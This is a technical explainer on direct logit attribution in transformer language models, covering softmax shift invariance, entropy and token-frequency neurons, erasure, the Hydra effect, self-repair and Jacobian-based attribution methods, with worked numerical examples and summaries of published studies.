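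The weighted mean only approximates the shared term. The log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs, so the weighted mean is either exact or too low, and when it is too low, every token's score is too high. A token can then score slightly above zero even though its probability falls. If the neuron in the example had added 3.6 to A instead of 3, A would score +0.04, while its probability would fall from 0.47 to 0.40.

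Weighting the contributions by the probabilities from the finished run, instead of those from the baseline, gives a bound in the other direction. By the same inequality, this mean is never too low. In the original example it is 3.72, which gives A an estimated change of −0.72, and the exact change of −0.56 lies between that and −0.28. If both estimates for a token have the same sign, that sign is certain. If their signs differ, as they do when A receives 3.6, the exact formula is needed. Evaluating it takes little compute, because it requires only the finished logits and the neuron's contributions.

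A weighted mean can be exact if its weights use the probabilities both with and without the neuron. Each token's weight is (p′ᵥ − pᵥ) / (log p′ᵥ − log pᵥ), where p′ᵥ is its probability with the neuron and pᵥ its probability without it, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Multiplying a token's change in log-probability by its unscaled weight gives its change in probability, and the changes in probability sum to zero over the vocabulary. The weighted mean of the changes in log-probability is therefore zero too, so the weighted mean of the contributions equals the shared term. In the example, the weights are 0.37, 0.61 and 0.02, and the weighted mean is 3.56, which matches the shared term. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) handle the softmax in this general way in *DeltaTrace*. Their method divides a change in a response's log-probability among the words of the prompt. It subtracts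 an average whose weights depend on the probabilities in two runs, one with the original words and one in which a neutral token masks them.

### Two tokens at a time

We can avoid averages altogether by comparing two tokens. Both have the same softmax denominator, so it cancels when we divide one probability by the other. The log of the ratio is just the difference between the two logits:

change in log (p of A / p of B) = c of A − c of B

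In the example, the difference is 3 − 4 = −1. A and B were equally likely without the neuron, but B is e times as likely as A with it. The formula is exact for contributions of any size and doesn't involve the baseline probabilities. The differences also add up over neurons, just as the contributions do, so using them is the easiest way to get an interpretable quantity from direct logit attribution.

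The difference works best when the question specifies which alternative to compare against. Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on handwritten digits by asking which pixels to erase so that a classifier would mistake an 8 for a 3 or a 6. They scored each pixel by its contribution to the original digit minus its contribution to the target digit, then erased up to 157 of the highest-scoring pixels (20% of the image). They measured the change in the log-odds between those two digits, so the other digits didn't matter for this test.

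When an open-ended prompt has no obvious rival token, the result depends on which token the researcher picks for comparison. The neuron in the example lowers A's logit by 1 relative to B's and raises it by 3 relative to C's. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reported only the second would make the neuron seem to promote A, even though it cuts A's probability almost in half.

We can also compare a token with all other tokens combined by using its log-odds. The neuron changes these by cₜ minus the log of the average factor over the other tokens, with each factor weighted by that token's share of their combined baseline probability. For A, the average factor over B and C is 48, whose log is 3.88, so A's log-odds fall by 0.88. If all other contributions are zero, the average factor is 1 and the log-odds rise by cₜ, as in the one-token case. But this comparison again requires the baseline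 probabilities, and the changes from individual neurons no longer sum to the total change.

The difference also doesn't show which of the two tokens moved. Suppose the neuron had added 0 to A, 1 to B and 5 to C. The difference between A and B is −1, as before, but now A's probability falls from 0.47 to 0.04 and B's from 0.47 to 0.11, while C takes most of the probability. Anyone who looked only at A and B would conclude that the neuron favours B, which is true relative to A but very misleading overall, because B also became much less likely.

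Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found a case like this in Google's Gemma 3-12B-IT. They studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which language models often answer with "Madrid" anyway. For questions the model got right, they compared the log-probabilities of its answer to the question without "not" (the original answer) and its answer to the question with "not" (the alternative, say "Paris"). When both answers are one token long, the softmax denominators cancel, so the gap is the logit difference. For longer answers, they added up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, and the denominators cancel only for the first token.

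They used gradients to pick out 256 neurons whose response to the negation appeared to favour the alternative most, and then changed the activations of these neurons at the last token of the prompt. Here are the average effects, in nats:

| Change to the 256 neurons | Original answer | Alternative | Gap in favour of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling their response to the negation | −8.26 | −1.06 | +7.20 |
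| Undoing their response to the negation | +4.05 | −2.47 | −6.52 |

The alternative becomes less likely in both rows, though a reader who saw only the last column would expect it to become more likely in the first. Doubling the response widened the gap by 7.20 nats because the original answer became much less likely. Since both answers lost probability, it must have gone to other answers. Yoon and colleagues report this and describe the effect as mainly a suppression of the original answer.

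These measured effects include whatever later layers did in response, so they are not logit contributions, but the gap is equally ambiguous in both cases. The gap was still good enough for stopping the model from answering "Madrid", because it doesn't matter much for that purpose where the probability goes. On questions where the model had wrongly repeated its original answer, doubling the neurons' response cut the repetitions from 100% to 58.6%.

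Training on a pair of tokens has a similar limit. Xia and colleagues train their small model on differences between two log-probabilities, because the gradient of such a difference is zero for every other token's logit. They measured a drop in leakage to tokens outside the intended transfer from 68.3% to 13.8%. Some leakage remained, partly because the other tokens still share a softmax denominator with the two being trained.

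### One number for all tokens

All of these quantities describe one token or one pair. To ask how much a neuron changed the prediction as a whole, we need a summary of all its contributions that ignores common shifts and gives little weight to implausible tokens. The KL divergence between the distributions with and without the neuron does both. It is the average change in log-probability, weighted by the probabilities with the neuron, so with the general rule it becomes

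KL divergence = Σᵥ p′ᵥcᵥ − log Σᵥ pᵥ·e^(cᵥ)

For small contributions, both terms are close to the probability-weighted mean. The first exceeds it by about the variance of the contributions, because the neuron moves probability towards the tokens with the largest ones. The second, the shared term, exceeds it by about half the variance. Subtract, and half the variance is left:

KL divergence ≈ ½ Σᵥ pᵥ (cᵥ − c̄)²

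Here c̄ is the probability-weighted mean, Σᵥ pᵥcᵥ. If the neuron contributes to only one token, the expression reduces to ½ p(1 − p)c². If it adds the same amount to every logit, the variance is zero however large that amount is. If the next token came up with the frequencies that the model predicts, removing the neuron's contributions would raise the average loss by exactly the KL divergence.

As with a single token, the approximation is poor for large contributions. In the example with contributions of 3, 4 and 0, half the variance is 0.48 nats and the exact divergence is 0.17 nats. At a tenth of the size (0.3, 0.4 and 0), they are 0.0048 and 0.0042 nats. The estimate for the larger contributions is nearly three times the exact value because the variance weights C's large deviation from the mean by C's baseline probability of 0.06, although the neuron reduces that probability to 0.002.

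Half the variance of two neurons' combined contribution also isn't the sum of their separate values, because the variance of a sum includes a term for how much the contributions vary together. Two neurons with identical small contributions have about four times the effect of one, and two neurons with opposite contributions cancel out. A neuron can therefore have a substantial variance on a prompt where another neuron cancels its contribution completely.

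## Can a neuron that adds almost nothing to any logit still change the prediction?

The calculations so far have held the scale s of the final normalisation fixed, but s depends partly on the neuron's output. Changing s rescales every other component's contribution to the logits. This effect is easiest to study in the last layer, where no later blocks process the neuron's output.

### Rescaling the other contributions

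A model with RMSNorm might have a residual stream of four entries and an unembedding that ignores the fourth because every token's vector has a zero there. In this example, the rest of the model produces the stream (1, 1, 1, 0), which gives logits of 4, 2 and 0 for three tokens. A last-layer neuron then adds (0, 0, 0, 3). Its logit weight is zero for every token, but the squares of the stream's entries now sum to 12 instead of 3, so s doubles and all the logits halve.

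| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without the neuron | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability without the neuron | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Neuron's logit contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit with the neuron | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability with the neuron | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The ranking is the same, but the model is much less confident. Direct logit attribution on the finished run gives the neuron a contribution of zero to each logit, and the other components' contributions add up to exactly 2, 1 and 0. You can't tell from that decomposition that they would have added up to 4, 2 and 0 without the neuron.

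Doubling s has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 2. Researchers usually measure the change by the entropy of the distribution, which is the probability-weighted average of minus the log-probability. Here it rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats. A neuron like this therefore acts as a hedge against confident errors. It raises the loss by 0.26 nats if token 1, the model's top prediction, is correct, but lowers it by 1.74 nats if token 3 is correct.

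A logit contribution adds a fixed amount to the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, whereas a change in s multiplies that log ratio. The same change in s therefore has a large effect when one token is far ahead and none when the two are tied. A change in s also can't change the ranking unless the normalisation has a learned bias, because s doesn't divide the bias.

How far s moves depends on the length and direction of the neuron's output. If the output is at right angles to the rest of the stream, it has to be long to have much effect. An output a tenth as long as the rest raises s by only 0.5%, which would lower the top token in the example from 0.867 to 0.866. At half the length, s rises by 12% and the top token falls to 0.84. The neuron in the table needed an output 1.7 times as long as everything else in the stream. An output that points along the rest of the stream is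 more effective, since a tenth of the length then raises s by 10%, and one that points the opposite way lowers s by 10%. (LayerNorm subtracts the mean first, so only what remains after that counts.)

### Entropy neurons

In 2023, Katz and Belinkov noticed neurons like this in GPT-2, which had unusually large output weights but barely interacted with the unembedding. Gurnee and colleagues later found them independently and named them entropy neurons, because raising their activation changed the entropy of the output more than raising the activation of other neurons did. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out how they operate.

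Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with large output weights and nearly the same logit weight for every token. To measure how similar the logit weights were, they divided each one by the lengths of the two vectors involved and took the variance over the vocabulary. A low variance means the neuron adds roughly the same amount to every logit, which barely changes the prediction because of shift invariance. The combination is odd because training with weight decay penalises large weights, so the weights of a neuron that did nothing should have shrunk. They inferred that these neurons must affect the output by some other route, and selected six of them for study.

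To explain how a long vector can have so little effect on the logits, Stolfo and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of the unembedding. This splits the residual stream into 768 perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how far a step of length 1 along it moves the logits overall. The values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th direction. The last dozen or so directions form what they call an effective null space, where a component can write a long vector without moving the logits much. All six entropy neurons write almost exclusively into this space.

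Researchers tested whether the six entropy neurons act through the normalisation by replacing each neuron's activation with its mean and measuring the absolute change in the loss. They did this once with the LayerNorm scale recomputed, which gives the total effect, and once with the scale held at its original value, which gives the direct effect. They averaged both effects over 25,600 tokens of web text, for these neurons and for 100 randomly selected ones. The two effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but they differed substantially for the entropy neurons, where the direct effect was in some cases only a small fraction of the total.

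Holding the scale s fixed seems to lose little of a typical last-layer neuron's effect, but it removes most of an entropy neuron's effect. A researcher could not tell which kind of neuron they had from a list of logit contributions, because a neuron with contributions near zero might be inactive or might be changing s.

Stolfo and colleagues tested one of the six, neuron 2378, on real text by capping its activation at its mean and measuring the loss on each token. Without the cap, the neuron slightly raised the loss where the model was right and prevented large losses where it was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron activated and reduced the loss.

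The neuron is especially active when text repeats. Attention heads called induction heads then find the earlier occurrence and predict the same continuation, often with high confidence. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens of web text twice in a row and capped neuron 2378 during the second copy. This lowered the entropy of the output by up to 70%. On repeated six-token phrases in natural text, the reduction was up to 20%. Disabling the strongest induction head substantially lowered the neuron's activation, so the neuron seems to respond to the copying by reducing the model's confidence in the copied prediction.

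### Other models

Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis on six other models and found entropy neurons in all of them. About 80% of these neurons' total effect went through the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% did in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. The type of normalisation doesn't explain the split, because GPT-2 and Pythia both use LayerNorm but have different results, while LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm and has a result similar to GPT-2's.

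They suspected that dropout enlarges the near-null space. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which encourages it to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of a small Pythia model, identical except that one was trained with dropout on the residual stream. That version had smaller singular values, especially among the last ten or so. This supports their hypothesis, but they didn't show that dropout creates entropy neurons, and they note that models trained without dropout can have entropy neurons too.

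The most direct confirmation of the mechanism comes from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a fixed number, one LayerNorm at a time, fine-tuning the model after each replacement. The resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals, but they no longer divide by the size of the stream, so an entropy neuron should have no way to act. The researchers identified the same three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after the change. Setting these neurons' activations to their means raised the loss in the original model and had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. In a control model fine-tuned with its LayerNorm intact, the neurons' effect weakened but didn't disappear.

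The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 nats against 2.86 for the original. The loss of the entropy neurons is a likely cause, but Baroni and colleagues think the increase in confidence is too large for it to be the only one. The attention and MLP blocks also received inputs whose size LayerNorm no longer controlled.

The same study gives a reason for caution about the result for random neurons. Baroni and colleagues computed how much each attention head in GPT-2 Small contributed to the correct token's logit, with the scale held fixed. They then subtracted each head's output from the final stream, recomputed the scale and measured how much the logit changed. The two figures differed by 49% of the average change, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In the model without LayerNorm, the two figures agreed exactly.

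This doesn't contradict Stolfo and colleagues. An attention head usually writes a much longer vector than a random neuron does, and Baroni and colleagues removed that vector entirely instead of setting it to its mean. They also compared single logits, so part of the discrepancy may be a shift common to all tokens, which wouldn't affect the loss. Baroni and colleagues' result still suggests that a fixed scale is safe only for components that contribute little to the length of the stream, and the neurons researchers single out for study often contribute more.

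In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) searched for entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They dropped large output weights as a criterion because, in Llama-3-8B, the neurons that wrote most into the near-null space had relatively small output weights. The original search method could have missed these neurons. Small weights don't necessarily mean a small effect on s, because the effect also depends on the neuron's activation and on how its output lines up with the rest of the stream.

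*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used the older recipe to study why models become more or less confident after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It reports that the entropy neurons of the base and post-trained models largely overlap and have similar output weights, and concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. That conclusion seems too strong, because the comparison covered only the weights, and a neuron with unchanged output weights can still fire more or less strongly after training.

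### Is the near-null space really harmless?

Entropy neurons are usually described as changing the model's confidence but not its choice of token. Tighidet and colleagues tested this on prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy" from the context, answer "France" from what it learned, or give some other answer. The researchers set each entropy neuron in the last layer to its mean activation and counted how many answers changed.

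In Phi-1.5, which had 12 such neurons, few answers changed. When the model had originally given neither the learned answer nor the context's answer, 2.5% of its answers switched to the context's answer, compared with 0.3% for random sets of 12 neurons. When it had originally given the learned answer, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for the random sets. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of the answers that had originally been neither switched to the context's answer. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the overall effect differed less clearly from that of random neurons.

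These switches in the top token are rare, but rescaling alone can't cause them. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm, which has no learned bias, so changing s doesn't change the ranking of tokens. The switches must come from the neurons' small direct contributions, presumably on prompts where two answers were nearly tied.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) shows that small contributions in these directions matter more than their size suggests. Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. On 1,024 documents, he replaced the part of the final stream in these directions with its average over other documents. For comparison, he made changes of the same length in random directions. The changes in the smallest directions moved the logits less than the random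 ones, as expected. Yet on average they changed the predicted distribution and the loss several times as much. This remained true when he recomputed the normalisation scale.

This is possible because a singular value, like the plain mean in the previous section, counts every token equally. Suppose a model is split evenly between "cup" and "glass". Raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the prediction. Making the same changes to two tokens with no chance of appearing moves the logits just as far but leaves the prediction the same. Xu found that the directions with the smallest singular values carry a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates. A direction can therefore have little effect on the logits overall and still shift the balance between those two candidates.

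The effect varied a lot between documents. Xu's changes in the smallest directions altered the distribution more than random ones in only 47–68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. He also changed everything the model had written in those directions rather than one neuron's output, and his 5% of directions is a wider band than the 1–2% that Stolfo and colleagues used. So his result doesn't overturn their finding that entropy neurons in GPT-2 act mainly through the normalisation. It does make "null space" a poor name in the models he tested, and it may help explain why the normalisation accounts for less than half of the effect in Pythia. Similarly, a low variance of logit weights over the whole vocabulary doesn't guarantee that the neuron changes the logits of the plausible tokens by similar amounts.

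### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues described a second kind of neuron that affects confidence, the token frequency neuron, which changes the logits directly. It adds to each token's logit an amount roughly proportional to the log of how often that token occurs in text. Depending on the sign, this makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely, or the reverse. Without useful context, a model can do no better than predict tokens by their overall frequencies, and in Pythia 410M the output was closer to those frequencies when its entropy was high.

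A neuron can change the output probabilities even if its contribution to each token's logit is unremarkable. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.5 and 5,000 fairly common tokens have a probability of 0.0001 each. A neuron adds 0.5 to the logit of each of the 5,000 and nothing to the top token's logit. Each of the 5,000 gains less than 0.00003 in probability, but together they gain 0.12, so the top token drops from 0.50 to 0.38 even though the neuron's contribution to its logit is zero.

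To find these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues ran a variant of their earlier experiment on Pythia 410M, whose public training text let them count the tokens. They set each last-layer neuron to its mean and measured the change in the loss, then repeated the measurement while keeping the logits' overall tilt towards common tokens fixed. For some neurons, much of the effect on the loss disappeared. They found similar neurons in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, where the tilt accounted for about 60% of the effect in the clearest cases. In GPT-2 Small, however, entropy neurons moved the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies more than token frequency neurons did.

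The sign of a neuron's logit weights can also be misleading. When neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M fires more strongly, it brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies, even though it suppresses common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model on average predicts common tokens too often relative to their frequency, and the neuron corrects this.

More recent work moves the emphasis from individual neurons to a direction that they share. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a single direction in the unembedding that approximately encodes the log-frequencies of tokens, in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with up to 405 billion parameters. They write the model's prediction as

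probability of a token ∝ (its frequency)^λ × (a term for the context)

The exponent λ measures how far the normalised stream extends along the direction. It is high at the start of a passage and falls as the context becomes more informative, but it stays high if the words are shuffled. In Llama-3.2-3B it averaged 0.46 after about 300 tokens of Wikipedia text.

Any component that writes along this direction, whether a neuron or an attention head, changes λ. With s fixed, their contributions to λ add up. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.003 to λ. For two tokens whose frequencies differ by a factor of 1,000, one of these neurons multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by only 1.02, but all 100 together multiply it by 8. Liu and colleagues therefore regard token frequency neurons as instances of a more general mechanism, and a search for individual neurons with a large effect could miss much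 of it.

Changing λ can also change which token ranks first. On one arithmetic problem about sharing cookies at a birthday party, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, and then left out the birthday boy. "Invited" had a probability of 16% but ranked below the comma. When Liu and colleagues reduced λ to 65% of its value, "invited" ranked first and the model reached the right answer. Over 1,536 such problems, this raised its accuracy from 87.7% to 89.4%. But they picked the best setting after seeing the results, and only two of the nine models they tested improved significantly.

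## What do later layers do with the neuron's output?

A neuron in any layer before the last also affects the logits indirectly, because its output is part of the input to later attention heads and MLP blocks. Its logit contribution measures only the direct effect. To measure the total effect, researchers change the neuron's output, let the model recompute everything after it and record the change in the logits. The total effect can be larger or smaller than the direct effect or have the opposite sign.

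### A two-layer example

Consider a model whose residual stream is a single number, which is also the logit of "tea". It has no normalisation. The embedding supplies 1 and neuron P in layer 1 adds 2, so neuron Q in layer 2 receives 3. Q's activation equals the number it receives, or zero if that number is negative. Without P, Q would receive 1. P's direct effect on "tea" is always 2, but its total effect depends on Q's output weight:

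| Q's output weight | Q's contribution | Logit with P | Logit without P | Total effect of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −4.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

In each row, the contributions of the embedding, P and Q add up to the logit with P. But direct logit attribution counts all of Q's output as Q's contribution, even though P raises Q's activation from 1 to 3.

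A neuron can also have a large total effect with no direct effect if it writes in a direction that the unembedding ignores but later layers use. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that about 1% of the model's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the addition problems when all the others were set to their mean activations. Of the 4,587 most important neurons, about 700 supplied 80% of the group's direct effect, and most of those with the largest direct effects were in the later layers. The remaining neurons presumably mattered mainly because later layers used their output.

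For such neurons, a list of top tokens can be seriously misleading. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), a study that translates small transformers into readable programs, calls such an interpretation "illusory" because the direct path is only a side effect of what the component does. If a neuron acts through a particular attention head, one should first multiply its output by that head's matrix and then by the unembedding.

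The logit contribution is still a reasonable measure of a neuron's direct effect. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) tested this for neurons in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small. Altering only the neurons' direct contribution to the logits gave the same pattern across tokens as unembedding their outputs, though the magnitudes differed.

### Erasure

The row with an output weight of −1 is an example of erasure, in which a later component removes what an earlier one wrote. The finished run then contains two large contributions of opposite sign that together have little effect on the prediction. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components do this to free up space in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the transformer has neurons.

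Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of later heads removing an earlier head's output in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. They measured how much of each component's output remained in the stream at later points. Nearly all of one first-layer attention head's output was still there after the second layer, but little remained after the third layer's attention block. Six of that block's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of the earlier head's output.

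To test whether the six heads were responding to the first one, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from the input that the six heads copy from. About 91% of the first head's output remained after the block, compared with 12% in a normal run. They then looked at the two most likely next tokens at each position in 30 samples of training text. The more the first head contributed to the logit difference between these tokens, the more the six heads contributed in the other direction (r = −0.70). On average, the six heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's contribution.

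The "adversarial" examples are four prompts on which direct logit attribution wrongly gives the first head a large role. One of them is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But when Janiak and colleagues replaced its input with 300 unrelated texts, its contribution stayed about the same. The same test greatly changed the contributions of four other heads that had scored highly on these prompts.

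The head's output does favour "bottom" in the sum, so Janiak and colleagues' conclusion that the head doesn't directly contribute to these predictions is slightly too strong. But the test shows that this contribution is unrelated to the cupboard, and the earlier measurements suggest that later heads cancel most of it. Janiak and colleagues studied only one head in one small model, so we can't infer much from their results about how common erasure is.

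### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much the logit changed.

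For most prompts and layers, the replacement did less damage than expected from the direct effect alone, even though it also disrupts the later layers that use the output. McGrath and colleagues traced this to two responses in those layers.

"The Hydra Effect" reports two responses to removing an attention layer. In its examples, another attention layer a little later in the network contributed much more to the top token. The effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the logit of the leading token, also pushed it down less when an attention layer that had promoted the token was missing.

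In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship was closest at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit between the removed layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from the MLP layers. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of teaching models to do this.

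In an intact model, an MLP layer that pushes down a token makes a visible negative contribution, while a backup component may contribute nothing until something else fails. In the two-layer example, we can replace Q with a neuron whose activation is 2 minus its input when the input is below 2, and zero otherwise. Its output weight is 2. With P present, the neuron receives 3 and adds nothing, so the logit is 3. Without P, it receives 1 and adds 2, so the logit is still 3. P's total effect is zero, as in the erasure case, but nothing cancels its contribution in the original run.

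*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component. Its method removes the main components first, then finds components whose removal now matters more than before. On a task where GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the right person's name, this method recovered the backup heads that earlier researchers had documented.

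Both responses can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten information-retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. The backup heads contributed more and more overall, while heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so. Subtracting the retrieval heads' output only from the backup heads' input did not produce the backup response, so the backup heads weren't simply reacting to the missing output.

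### How much of a head's effect returns?

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda measured compensation for individual attention heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. Self-repair is the difference between this change and the change in the head's own direct effect:

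self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Averaged over a million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair. Several other models showed it too, especially in their later layers, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the model hardly compensated for a missing head, and on others it overcompensated, so that the correct token's logit rose when a head that had promoted it was removed. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but these had no clear relationship to the effect of removing it. An average repair rate therefore can't be used to correct a contribution on a particular prompt.

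Some of the repair came from the final normalisation, which rescales every contribution when the length of the stream changes. If s is the scale before the head's removal and s′ the scale after it, then for a head with nothing downstream except the normalisation

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, to which the head contributed 0.5, and removing the head makes s/s′ equal to 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.3 to the logit and losing the contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A rival token with a logit of 5 and no contribution from the head rises by 0.1, so the logit difference falls by 0.31. This is more than the fall in the correct token's logit but less than the 0.5 the head contributed.

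Rushing and Nanda found that removing a head usually shortened the stream. For a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, s/s′ exceeded 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects. When they set the head's output to zero instead of replacing it, the ratio exceeded 1 on all of them. Zeroing a head could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had contributed positively to it.

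Across models and many layers, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This average covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effects. Rushing and Nanda also capped each token's share between 0% and 100%, because uncapped shares gave extreme averages. They consider the figure a sign that rescaling matters, not a precise estimate. At one point they describe it as a share of all self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the head's direct effect.

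### Single neurons

These experiments removed attention heads or whole layers. The mechanisms should also apply to neurons, because a later component receives only the sum in the stream and responds to a given vector the same way regardless of which component wrote it. The percentages may differ for neurons, because a typical neuron writes a much shorter vector than a head. Removing a neuron therefore changes the scale less, and the change may be too small to activate a backup.

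There is better evidence that neurons compensate for removed attention heads. Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from later layers, all before the last MLP block, and measured how each neuron in that block responded. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in that block, the strongest one made up for at least a tenth of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Most of the strongest neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the head was removed. The strongest neurons also differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens where the repair was largest.

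Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied cases where neurons are both the cause and the response. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct it was a single neuron. Giving it the activation it would have had on the opposite statement reduced the margin in favour of the right answer, summed over a true and a false version of the statement, from 7.78 to 3.67.

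Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal from these core neurons gradually, rather than only switching the neurons to another value. Many later neurons and other directions in the weights responded in proportion. Of the 81 tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these counteracted the core neurons. As the core signal was weakened and then reversed, one such neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from lowering the margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. Within the normal range of activations, straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model).

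Ahmad and colleagues therefore argue that apparent self-repair is opposition that is always present and weakens when its target does. This fits the erasure neurons well. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads that the researchers could test also responded in proportion, and all seven pulled against the heads whose signal was changed. These results don't rule out dormant backups, because the other three heads didn't fit the pattern and the true-or-false experiment covered only components whose top or bottom tokens related to truth or falsity. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses the researchers checked. This doesn't conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, which was a share of an attention head's direct effect.

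### Following the indirect routes

Some newer methods try to include later layers in the attribution itself. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, do this with Jacobians. The Jacobian of a block is a matrix that gives the change in the block's output for a very small change in its input. If J₁ to Jₙ are the Jacobians of the n later blocks and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the effect on token t of a small increase in neuron i's activation, per unit of increase, is

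uₜ · (I + Jₙ) … (I + J₁) wᵢ

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route through the later blocks. The term with only identity matrices is the direct route and equals the logit weight, while the others are indirect routes. In the two-layer example, J₁ is Q's output weight, so a unit of P's output changes the logit by 1 plus that weight. Multiplying this by P's output of 2 gives 3, 1, 0 and −1, the total effects in the table.

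The method holds the Jacobians fixed at their values on a reference input. Jacobians describe the effects of small changes around that input, and removing a neuron isn't always a small change. The backup neuron in the earlier example is inactive on the original run, so its Jacobian is zero. Query Lens would therefore assign P an effect of 2, although removing P changes nothing. The derivation by Lee and colleagues also omits the normalisation for brevity.

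They tested Query Lens on features from sparse autoencoders, not on neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each of these features has an activation and a fixed output vector, as a neuron does, so the formula is the same for both. To test the predictions, Lee and colleagues artificially activated each feature on 100 neutral sentence openings, such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. They then checked how many of these tokens the method had listed in advance:

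| Model | Direct effect only | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% |

Query Lens did better on every model, though it still missed about 85% or more of the tokens. Its relative advantage was larger for features in earlier layers, where the output passes through more blocks. Its lists were also easier to interpret. For one GPT-2 feature, the direct effect gave fragments such as "resil" and "soDeliveryDate", while Query Lens gave "forestry", "deforestation" and "zoo". A related method, the J-lens, uses one average Jacobian from a given layer to the top of the network. *MicroLens* (2026) describes this Jacobian as estimated once on web text. Averaging removes the dependence on a single reference input, but it also loses what is specific to a prompt.

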